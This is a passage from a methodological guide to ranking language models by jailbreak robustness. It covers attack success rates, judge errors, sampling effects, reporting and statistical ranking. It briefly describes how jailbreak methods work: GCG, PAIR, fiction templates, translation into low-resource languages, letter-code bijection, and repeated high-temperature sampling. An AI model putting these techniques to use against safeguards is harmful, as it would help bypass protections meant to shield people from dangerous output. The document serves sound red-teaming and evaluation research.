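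When the two tests rank the targets differently, which ranking matters more depends on who is likely to attack. The fixed-set result is more relevant if attackers are likely to copy known jailbreaks from the internet. The adaptive result is more relevant if they have time and a capable model, although it is harder to compare across studies.

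## Keeping attempts and judging equal

Even when two targets face equally good attacks, their scores aren't comparable if one faced more attempts or if the judge counted successes more readily for it. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities it makes sense to compare. Comparing an ASR over fifty attempts with an ASR over one attempt is a mistake much like comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately estimates its quantity. This condition fails if, for example, the judge mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones.

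### How success grows with the number of attempts

If each try on a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

probability of at least one success in *K* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. It succeeds at least once about 60% of the time with 90 tries and about 98% of the time with 400, even though each try is no more effective. A test can include unplanned extra tries, for instance when an attacker regenerates rejected drafts and sees the target's answers between drafts.

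Attempts are not independent in several common cases. An attacker that revises its prompt after each refusal may do much better on the tenth try than on the first, or may keep repeating an approach that doesn't work. If the target always picks its most probable next word, sending it the same prompt again normally produces the same answer.

The formula also applies to a single request, not to an average over requests. Suppose every request has a 1% chance of working on each try against target X. Against target Y, 4% of requests work half the time and the rest never work.

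| | ASR with 1 try | ASR with 90 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Target X | 1% | 60% |
| Target Y | 2% | 4% |

Y looks less robust than X when each is tested with one try, and far more robust when each is tested with 90. Both results are correct, but an evaluator who tested X with 90 tries and Y with one would learn very little about how their robustness compares.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found a reversal of this kind between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. A method that makes random small changes to the text was less successful than its rival, ADV-LLM, with one try per request, but had overtaken it by 15 tries. They also derived a way to predict the ASR for a large number of tries, *N*, from a smaller number, *n*:

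ASR after *N* tries ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR after *n* tries) × (*n* ÷ *N*)^*α*

The exponent *α* depends on how the chance of success varies between requests, and is small when many requests have almost no chance of working. If two targets both have an ASR of 30% after 10 tries, but *α* is 0.1 for one and 0.3 for the other, their predicted ASRs after 1,000 tries are 56% and 82%. Using 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the ASR after 1,000 tries with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simple baseline. The method assumes independent tries, so it doesn't cover attackers that learn from refusals.

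The ASR also depends on the rule for combining tries. Most studies count a request as broken if any try succeeds, while *The Great Pretender* (2026) also considers a stricter rule that requires every try to succeed. If each try works half the time, five tries give an ASR of 97% under the usual rule and 3% under the strict one.

### One answer against the best of 392

Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from a 2023 study that compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. It reported an ASR of 89% for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG, the search guided by the target's internals. For GCG, the researchers sampled only one answer per request, after 500 steps of search. For Generation Exploitation, they sampled 8 answers under each of 49 settings for generating text, and a scoring model picked the most promising of the 392. If a request has a 1% chance of working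 each time, 392 answers have a 98% chance of including at least one success. The two rates therefore don't show which method is more effective.

Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 answers per request under each setting to see how much the settings themselves contributed. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the ASR for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the target's word choices are). The share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance. Most of the method's apparent advantage came from sampling many answers, combined with the added variety at higher temperatures.

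They then tried repeated sampling with no jailbreak. They took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. At least one of the 50 answers counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the earlier comparison had reached 88% on this model, and many of the others were below 60%.

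The 83% is probably too high as an estimate of harmful answers. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many of the 160 requests aren't clearly harmful. Their judge was a classifier that Nguyen and colleagues later compared with other judges in a similar experiment, sending 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8. The classifier counted 80% of the requests as broken, while a stricter judge counted 50% and an informal reading by hand suggested about 42%. Even at 42%, repetition raised the success rate, because none of the three judges had counted any successes when the model answered each request once. An evaluator who allows an attacker 50 tries should also send the unaltered base prompt 50 times, or the attack will get credit for successes that come from repetition alone.

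### When the search changes along with the number of attempts

Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. In a follow-up on Vicuna-7B, they changed the number of attempts allowed for two of the attacks. These were DeepInception, their science-fiction template, and rewriting, in which the target model itself repeatedly rephrases the request.

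| | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original limits | 1 answer | 5 searches of up to 5 rounds |
| ASR | 32% | 64% |
| Revised limits | 5 answers | 1 search of up to 5 rounds |
| ASR | 66% | 16% |

Rewriting led by 32 points under the original limits and trailed by 50 under the revised ones. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of attempts. Rewriting also went from five starting points to one, and since each revision builds on the last, a single search that starts badly may never recover. The researchers didn't repeat the runs, so they don't know how much the rates would vary by chance.

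To equalise attempts, an evaluator has to fix both the number of answers from the target and how the attacker may arrange them. Attacks that get the same number of answers can still use different amounts of computation, since some call the attacker model or the judge many times for each prompt they send. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for jailbreak tests, records queries, time and arithmetic operations, and separates the computation used to find a prompt from that used to sample answers to it. For ranking targets, a limit on answers is usually fairer than a limit on time, because a large, slow target would face fewer attempts in the same hour and could look more robust for that reason alone.

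### How judge errors enter the score

Let *α* now stand for the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that, with one answer per request, the expected result is:

recorded ASR = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

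In their example, two targets have the same true success rate, and the judge correctly judges 80% of the answers from each, but it makes different kinds of errors on the two. The last column gives their published results, which imply the two error rates in the preceding columns.

| | True success rate | TPR | FPR | Recorded ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 50% | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| Target B | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |

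B looks 14 points less robust, and checking the judge's overall accuracy on each target would not reveal the problem.

Something similar may have happened in a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. Beyer and colleagues estimated from a chart that the automatic judge had recorded ASRs of about 12% for o1 and 21% for Sonnet, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.004). When people checked the answers, the rates were 8% for o1 and 10% for Sonnet, a difference that chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.38). The judge had overcounted both models' failures, but Sonnet's by more.

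Changing the judge can reverse which of two targets appears more robust. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the same attack had an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT-based judge.

### How the attacker's writing style changes judge errors

Attackers can affect the judge indirectly, because a target tends to answer in the style of the prompt. A request set in a story often gets a story back, and judges may find harm harder to recognise in fiction than in plain instructions. Suppose that a share *w* of the harmless answers to an attacker's prompts are stories. Then:

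FPR for this attacker = *w* × FPR on stories + (1 − *w*) × FPR on plain answers

The same calculation with harmful answers gives the TPR. The same judge can therefore record different ASRs for two attackers with different styles, even if their true success rates are equal.

For example, suppose a judge wrongly flags 30% of harmless stories and 5% of harmless plain answers, and correctly flags 90% of harmful answers in either style. Attackers A and B both truly succeed 10% of the time. Stories make up 10% of the harmless answers to A's prompts and 80% of those to B's, so the judge's FPR is 7.5% for A and 25% for B. The recorded ASRs are about 16% and 32%. If A and B were attacking themselves, B would look half as robust as A because more of the harmless answers to its prompts are stories.

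Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment shows how large such effects can be. They used three judges:

- Keyword matching counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success.
- A fine-tuned classifier, trained on human preferences between answers, gives each answer a risk score.
- A rubric-based judge, the model Qwen3-30B, follows the written criteria of StrongREJECT, an existing jailbreak test. It scores any refusal as 0 and rates other answers from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing they are. The published formula for those answers is (specificity + convincingness − 2) ÷ 8, and a score above 0.5 is a success.

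One family of attacks translated the requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, which most models know poorly. Its ASR across the three targets was 96.0% under keyword matching, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the rubric-based judge. It ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and last under the rubric. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the final answers from Vicuna, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such an answer as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it doesn't help with the request.

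The classifier was sometimes stricter than the rubric-based judge. It gave DeepInception's stories a success rate of 0%, compared with 37.3% from the rubric-based judge. Nguyen and colleagues note that disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, since the two may define success differently. They also hadn't validated the rubric-based judge against human labels.

The order of the targets was more stable than the order of the attacks. Averaged over all eight attacks, every judge found Llama 2 the most robust and Vicuna the least. The results for PAIR, in which Vicuna-13B wrote and revised the prompts, were different:

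| Judge | Attacks | Llama 2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | All eight | 45% | 87% | 74% |
| Classifier | All eight | 15% | 28% | 18% |
| Rubric | All eight | 10% | 47% | 23% |
| Keyword matching | PAIR only | 88% | 96% | 90% |
| Classifier | PAIR only | 60% | 44% | 34% |
| Rubric | PAIR only | 8% | 34% | 20% |

Under PAIR, Llama 2 is the least robust target according to the classifier and the most robust according to the rubric-based judge. With only 50 requests, chance could explain some of the smaller gaps, but probably not Llama 2's 26-point deficit against Qwen3 under the classifier or its 26-point lead over Vicuna under the rubric. Averaging over many attacks seems to have hidden this disagreement, so results from a single attacker call for caution.

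*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic judges with human labels on 6,642 answers and finds that the judges' accuracy depends on the combination of attack and target. On unaltered requests, for example, one widely used judge correctly classified 45% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B. The study's conclusion that judges do little better than chance in adversarial tests is too pessimistic for ordinary use, because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the obvious refusals, which judges usually get right. Accuracy still differed between combinations, so checking a judge on one target does not show that it works equally well on the rest.

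### More attempts also mean more false positives

When any flagged answer counts as a success, every attempt adds another chance for the judge to flag a harmless answer by mistake. In Nguyen and colleagues' hypothetical case, a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed attacks. With 50 attempts per request and independent errors, the measured ASR would be about 39.5% even if the target never gave a harmful answer.

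Small differences in a judge's error rates grow in the same way. If a judge's FPR is 0.5% on one perfectly robust target and 2% on another, the targets' recorded ASRs differ by 1.5 points with one attempt. With 50 attempts, the recorded ASRs are 22% and 64%. Giving both targets the same number of attempts doesn't solve this problem, and adding more attempts makes it worse.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared attacks on a small Gemma model. Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the request and can try thousands of versions, had the highest recorded ASR. After the researchers multiplied each ASR by the share of flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful, Best-of-N had the lowest. This correction accounts for false positives but not for harmful answers the judge missed, so it may understate the success of attacks where such misses are common.

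The bias can be stronger still when the judge also guides the attack, because the attacker may learn to raise the judge's score instead of getting harmful answers. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports ASRs for a single attack, I-GCG, ranging from 6% with a Qwen judge to 88% with a Gemma judge. Each judge guided and scored its own run of the attack, so the range reflects differences in both prompts and scoring. Nguyen and colleagues' PAIR results have a milder version of the problem, since Qwen3-30B both guided the search and served as the rubric-based judge.

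### Software settings that change the result

Even with equal attempts and a perfect judge, the software that runs the target can change its ASR. Input to a chat model should follow a particular template, with markers for where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and often a system message with standing instructions. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B on 100 requests and changed one setting at a time. A careful researcher might have used any of the versions they tested.

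| Setting | ASR |
|---|---|
| Meta's template and a strict token filter | 77% |
| Default template from Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform | 85% |
| Usual token filter | 78% |
| Non-English characters and symbols allowed | 73% |
| Target compressed to 8-bit numbers | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

With 100 requests, some of the smaller differences may be noise, but the 30-point drop without a system message is too large to be noise. Testing one target with its system message and another without could by itself determine which ranks higher.

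The token filter matters because GCG searches over tokens, not text. When a prompt is converted to text and back to tokens, neighbouring characters can merge, so some token sequences that work in experiments are impossible to type. *AdversariaLLM* checks the whole conversation for such merges instead of only the part the attack added. Over 3,000 GCG runs, this changed which candidates were allowed in 94% of runs, though it raised the overall share of candidates rejected by only about 2 percentage points.

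Stricter handling of tokens, together with other corrections such as the placement of invisible spaces, raised the ASR by up to 28 points. Beyer and colleagues had earlier found that a misplaced space alone lowered GCG's success rate against Llama 2 from 91% to 63%, also a 28-point difference. The toolbox is from the same research group, and its figure also comes from GCG on Llama 2, so the two figures may largely reflect the same fault.

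Attacker models write ordinary text, so impossible token sequences aren't a concern. Templates, system messages and compression still are, although both groups measured their effects only on GCG, and the effects may be larger or smaller for other attacks. Batching, which means running several prompts through a model together, can also change the answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, batched answers matched those from prompts run alone only 19% of the time with the standard code and 71% of the time with *AdversariaLLM*'s code. Some templates insert the current date, so the same test can give different answers on different days.

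### A procedure for equal attempts and judging

The evaluator can control most of these differences by fixing the following before the test begins:

1. **Attempts.** Allow the same number of target answers per base prompt for every pair of attacker and target, arranged in the same number of searches. Send the unaltered base prompt equally often as a baseline.
2. **Stopping.** Use the full number of attempts even after the judge flags a success. If the attack stops at the first flagged answer and that answer turns out to be harmless, it loses the chance to find a real success later. Where the full number is too expensive, stop every attack after the same number of flagged answers. If only a fifth of flagged answers are truly harmful, one flagged answer contains a real success 20% of the time, and ten contain at least one about 89% of the time, assuming independence.
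3. **Target settings.** Use each developer's recommended template and system message, and keep compression, answer length and the randomness of generation as similar as possible. The templates will differ between targets, because forcing one model's template on another would be a fault in itself.
4. **Judge.** Use one final judge that plays no part in guiding the attacks. Give it the base prompt and the answer, but not the attacker's wording or the names of the models.

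The remaining step is to estimate the judge's errors separately for each attacker and target. The weighted sampling from the validity audit works here too, provided the readers don't know the judge's verdicts. Suppose the judge counts 200 of 1,000 base prompts as broken. Readers check 100 of those and confirm 60, then check 100 of the other 800 and find 5 successes the judge missed. The corrected ASR is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 16%. Checking only the flagged prompts would give 12%. With several attempts per base prompt, readers have to look through all the answers to find a missed success, so the amount of reading grows with the number of attempts.

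If the evaluator already knows the judge's error rates, there is a shortcut. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that amounts to solving the judge-error formula for the true rate:

true ASR = (recorded ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This correction gives 50% for both of the targets that the judge scored at 46% and 60%. It requires the judge to have the same TPR and FPR on the labelled answers as on the test answers, though the share of successes can differ. Error rates measured on one attacker's prompts may therefore give the wrong correction for another's. The division also magnifies errors when the judge is poor. If its TPR is 55% and its FPR is 45%, a one-point error in the recorded ASR becomes a ten-point error in the corrected one.

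Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence. That is enough to detect a badly failing judge but not to rank targets with similar results. In the example with 200 checked base prompts, the corrected ASR of 16% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the evaluator could confidently rank two targets measured this way only if they differed by about 6 points or more. A three-by-three grid of attackers and targets would need 200 checks for each pair, or 1,800 in total. If that is too many, the evaluator should start with the pairs whose order would change if judge errors differed by a plausible amount.

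## Reporting a ranking so that others can check it

The choice of attacker, filter, counting rule or judge can change which target looks most robust, so a reader can't judge a ranking from the final attack success rates (ASRs) alone. Nguyen and colleagues list what another researcher would need in order to repeat a jailbreak evaluation. When language models write the attacks and a filter removes some of them, the evaluator should publish:

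- the name, version, instructions and settings of every attacker and target model, and the dates of the runs
- the number of base prompts each attacker refused to rewrite, and the share of its prompts that passed the filter
- the filter's thresholds and the models that computed its scores
- the ASR for each pair of attacker and target, before and after filtering
- the number of attempts, the rule for counting rejected prompts, and the weights behind any average
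- the results of the validity audit for each attacker, with the sample size
- the judge's version, instructions and measured error rates
- the outcome for every base prompt, including failed calls and retries

The dates matter because companies withdraw models. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight models by how consistently they identified a prompt's structure, and four were no longer available ten weeks later. The report should also include small analysis decisions. Sarkar measured some prompts more than once, and switching between two reasonable rules for merging the results changed four of the eight models' scores.

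The limit on answer length is also easy to leave out. Chouldechova and colleagues note that HarmBench reported lower ASRs when targets wrote longer answers. They suspect that the judge makes different errors on long answers, since extra text rarely makes a harmful answer harmless.

### A filled-in example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Three attackers, K, L and M, each try to rewrite the same 1,000 base sentences for a classification test. Targets P, Q and R receive the same prompts, with one attempt per prompt. The filter requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 and a perplexity below the 99th percentile of the base sentences, and a separate model checks the labels.

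| | Attacker K | Attacker L | Attacker M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | K-2, March 2026 | L-large, June 2026 | M-mini, June 2026 |
| Refused to rewrite | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Accepted by the filter | 900 (90%) | 800 (80%) | 500 (50%) |
| Invalid in an audit of 200 accepted prompts | 8 (4%) | 12 (6%) | 20 (10%) |
| ASR against P, before and after filtering | 21%, 18% | 18%, 13% | 24%, 10% |
| ASR against Q, before and after filtering | 22%, 19% | 16%, 11% | 28%, 14% |
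| ASR against R, before and after filtering | 33%, 30% | 26%, 21% | 31%, 18% |

The ASR before filtering covers all 1,000 base sentences and counts refusals as failed attacks, while the ASR after filtering covers only accepted prompts. Readers can count rejected prompts as failures by multiplying the ASR after filtering by the acceptance rate, which gives M an ASR of 5% against P.

M has the highest average ASR before filtering and the lowest afterwards, which means many of its apparent successes came from prompts that the filter rejected. A table with only the filtered averages (13.7% for P, 14.7% for Q and 23.0% for R) would not show this, or that P does better than Q against K and M but worse against L.

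### Testing whether the order is stable

The evaluator can first recompute the ranking with different thresholds, and then with each attacker left out in turn. Continuing the invented example:

| Version of the analysis | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 13.7% | 14.7% | 23.0% |
| Looser similarity threshold (0.85) | 15.9% | 15.6% | 25.1% |
| Stricter similarity threshold (0.95) | 11.8% | 13.0% | 20.2% |
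| Without attacker K | 11.5% | 12.5% | 19.5% |
| Without attacker L | 14.0% | 16.5% | 24.0% |
| Without attacker M | 15.5% | 15.0% | 25.5% |

R is always the least robust, but P and Q change places in two of the six versions. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content-moderation models, does the same with source datasets instead of attackers. Leaving out any one of BeaverTails, XSTest and Ethics didn't change the ranking of five models by classification performance. Leaving out BeaverTails or Ethics slightly changed their ranking by how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

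The evaluator can vary the judge's instructions in the same way. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models under 12 versions of a judge's prompt. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, but some in the middle swapped places.

Rankings can also depend on which base prompts happened to be in the test. The bootstrap estimates this by resampling them:

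1. Draw 1,000 base prompts at random from the original 1,000, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each prompt drawn, take all of its results, from every attacker and target.
3. Recompute the ASRs and rank the targets.
4. Repeat the process, say, 10,000 times.

The evaluator then reports how often each target held each rank. In Sarkar's study, the two least consistent models kept their ranks in 99% and 86% of the resamples, the top two in 68% each, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. The ranking was therefore reliable for the worst model but not for the first-place model, which had usable results for only three prompts.

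Every target has to be scored on the same sample of prompts because some prompts are harder for all of them. Suppose 900 prompts succeed 162 times (18%) against one target and 198 times (22%) against another. The separate 95% confidence intervals overlap (15.5% to 20.5% and 19.3% to 24.7%), but comparing the results prompt by prompt can still show a difference. If 138 of the prompts succeed against both targets, 24 succeed against only the first and 60 against only the second. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is then about 2 to 6 points, so the first target is more robust on prompts of this kind. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a comparison of systems that identify word meanings, also uses a paired test for close comparisons instead of checking whether separate intervals overlap.

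What to resample depends on what the evaluator wants to generalise to. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, using 100 wordings of the instructions. The models were clearly separated when every answer counted as its own observation. But when the analysis treated each subject as one observation, three models could each have been fourth. The second approach is more appropriate if the ranking is meant to hold for new subjects.

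If an evaluator's base prompts come from a few dozen topics, resampling whole topics is safer. Three attackers are too few to resample usefully, so leaving out one attacker at a time is more informative. Even then, the test can't show what a fourth, quite different attacker would do.

The bootstrap also reuses the responses the evaluator already has, so it doesn't measure how much the results would change if the attackers wrote new prompts or the targets answered again. Nguyen and colleagues recommend repeating complete runs to measure this, and point out that many responses within one run are not a substitute.

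### When two targets should share a rank

In the invented example, P's average ASR is one point lower than Q's. Suppose the bootstrap gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.7 to 2.7 points for Q's ASR minus P's, and P has the lower ASR in 88% of resamples. The interval includes zero, and two of the other analyses reversed the order, so the evaluator should report P and Q as tied for first and R as third.

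The 88% makes P's lead look more secure than it is. When two targets are equally robust, one will usually still be slightly ahead by luck, and every resample comes from data that contain that lead. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by drawing only *N*^0.9 items from a test with *N* items, or about 500 from 1,000. Smaller resamples vary more, so a small accidental lead affects the order less. In the example, drawing fewer items would lower P's share of first places from 88% to about 80%.

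Applying the method to SWE-bench Verified, a programming test with 500 tasks, put 13 of the 173 models in the leading group. Two models shared the top score of 79.2%. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third model came first in 26.4%.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues also estimated that the top score was about 0.9 points too high, because the highest score tends to reflect good luck as well as ability. For the same reason, the lowest ASR in a robustness ranking is likely to be slightly too low.

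Neuhof and Benjamini describe a way to turn paired comparisons into a range of ranks for each target:

best possible rank = 1 + number of targets that are significantly more robust

worst possible rank = number of targets − number of targets that are significantly less robust

P and Q both get the range 1–2, and R gets 3. With many targets, the evaluator also has to correct for the number of comparisons, since some differences will look significant by chance.

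A tie of this kind means the test couldn't separate the targets. It doesn't prove that they are equally robust. To claim that they are practically equal, the evaluator has to decide in advance on the largest difference that would still be unimportant. If that margin is 3 points, the whole interval from −0.7 to 2.7 lies within it, and P and Q are practically equal in this test. If the margin is 2 points, the interval extends beyond it, and the test doesn't show whether they are practically equal.

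Groups of tied targets can also mislead. P might not differ significantly from Q, nor Q from a fourth target, S, even though P is clearly more robust than S. *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark for generating stories with images and speech, avoids treating chains of non-significant differences as tied groups. Reporting a range of ranks for each target, with the paired differences, is more informative than dividing the targets into groups.

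### Publishing results for every attack setting

Most jailbreak methods have settings that affect how well they work, and papers often report only the best result. In May 2026, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, proposed that researchers publish the ASR for every configuration they tested, together with two summary measures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) compares the best configuration with the average:

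VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) ÷ best ASR

It is 0 if all configurations work equally well and close to 1 if only a few work at all. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of base prompts on which at least one configuration succeeded:

UC = base prompts broken by any configuration ÷ base prompts tested

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal tested two attack families on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The first was PAIR, with Llama-3.1-8B as the attacker. They tested nine configurations, combining three templates for the attacker's instructions with one, two or three rounds of revision. The second was bijection learning, which teaches the target a letter code through examples and then sends the request in that code. They tested 36 configurations, varying the number of examples and the number of letters that the code leaves unchanged.

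| Attack | Target | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | UC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR | Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection learning | Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection learning | Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection learning | Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

For PAIR, the VSM covers all nine configurations, but the UC covers only the three templates with three rounds of revision.

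Unlike the best ASR, the two measures show how well an attack usually performs and how many requests are vulnerable to at least one version of it. On Mistral-7B, the best version of bijection learning had an ASR of 81%, about five times that of the average version. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best version broke 17 requests, but 43 were vulnerable to at least one version. Readers can't calculate the 43 from a list of ASRs, because they need to know which requests each version broke.

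One objection is that a real attacker would choose the best configuration, so its attack success rate is the relevant one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal agree that researchers should report that rate, but point out that an attacker can also try several configurations on the same request.

But both measures need careful interpretation. VSM depends on which configurations the researchers include. In the bijection results for Mistral-7B, 15 of the 36 configurations never succeeded. If the researchers had included only the six configurations with the most successful code setting, the VSM would have been 0.19 instead of 0.80, although the best attack would have been the same. By the paper's definition, that setting leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the request isn't encoded. The same setting also produced the best results on the other two targets. Testing the plain requests would have shown how much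 of this success was due to the attack.

UC rises with the number of attempts, since each additional configuration gives the attacker another try. With three rounds of revision, PAIR's three templates succeeded against Mistral-7B 53%, 55% and 69% of the time. If their successes had been independent, together they would have succeeded on 1 − 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31, or 93%, of the requests. The actual figure was 88%, so the result doesn't show that the templates suit different requests, although Maple, Kumar and Tapwal argue that it does. They didn't test whether running one template three times would have helped as much.

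An evaluator with several attacker models can treat each one as a configuration. For target P in the invented example, the best ASR is 18%, the mean is 13.7%, and the VSM is 0.24. The VSM measures how much the attackers differ, not the target's robustness. A UC is comparable between targets only if they faced the same configurations and number of attempts.

### Why readers need the formula behind a score

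Some studies combine several results into one robustness score. SelfPrompt's score combines a target's accuracy on the original sentences (*O*) with its accuracy on the adversarial ones (*A*):

robustness = sin(π/2 × *A* × (1 − *O*^*j* ÷ *j*))

Pei and colleagues set *j* to 1.7. They subtract a term based on *O* because, if two targets have the same accuracy under attack, the one with lower accuracy before the attack has lost less.

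A reader can recompute Gemma2-2B's published score of 0.620 in one set-up from its accuracy before the attack (0.568) and under it (0.549). Raising 0.568 to the power 1.7 gives 0.382, and dividing that by 1.7 gives 0.225. Multiplying 0.549 by 1 − 0.225 gives 0.426, and sin(π/2 × 0.426) is 0.620.

The table compares this result with the results for two other models in the same set-up and for two hypothetical targets that the attack doesn't affect.

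| Target | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Share of accuracy lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.302 | 0.287 | 5% | 0.404 |
| GPT-4o | 0.583 | 0.432 | 26% | 0.496 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.568 | 0.549 | 3% | 0.620 |
| Guesses at random | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0% | 0.458 |
| Always right | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% | 0.603 |

GPT-4o lost a quarter of its accuracy and Llama-3.1 hardly any, yet GPT-4o has the higher score because the formula gives most weight to accuracy under attack. Someone who saw only the scores would probably assume that Llama-3.1 had been more affected. But Llama-3.1's small loss isn't good evidence of robustness, because a target that can't do the task has little accuracy to lose. The test has three equally common labels, so guessing would be right a third of the time, and Llama-3.1 scored below that even before the attack.

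For targets unaffected by the attack, the score rises with accuracy up to about 76% and then falls, so a score like this can't be read as a simple scale from fragile to robust. A target that got every sentence right would score lower than Gemma2-2B, which got more than 40% of them wrong.

The ranking also depends on *j*, which the definition allows to take any value from 1 upwards. With *j* = 1, Llama-3.1 would score 0.31 and GPT-4o 0.28, which reverses their order. Pei and colleagues don't explain why they chose 1.7, and they seem to have used another value at some stage. Their discussion gives scores of 0.662 and 0.679 for the two Gemma2 models in this set-up, while their table has 0.620 and 0.631. The formula gives the higher figures with *j* = 2.

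Some of the published scores don't follow from the formula. When Llama-3.1 wrote the original medical sentences itself and had no worked examples, its accuracies were 0.333 and 0.324. These give a score of about 0.45, but the appendix lists 0.510. The appendix table covers four models in 12 set-ups. The scores in its first five rows match the published accuracies, but those in the other seven don't.

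Some of the errors are probably copying mistakes. The value 0.510 is also Gemma2-2B's score for the same set-up in the main table. In the next row of the appendix, three of the four scores match other models' scores in the corresponding row of the main table.

Because of the errors, three of the printed rows put Llama-3.1 ahead of GPT-4o. When the scores are recalculated, GPT-4o leads in all 12 rows. Readers can discover this only because Pei and colleagues published the formula and both accuracies. The version published at the COLING conference in January 2025 has the same errors, and the conference archive listed no correction to the paper as of February 2026.
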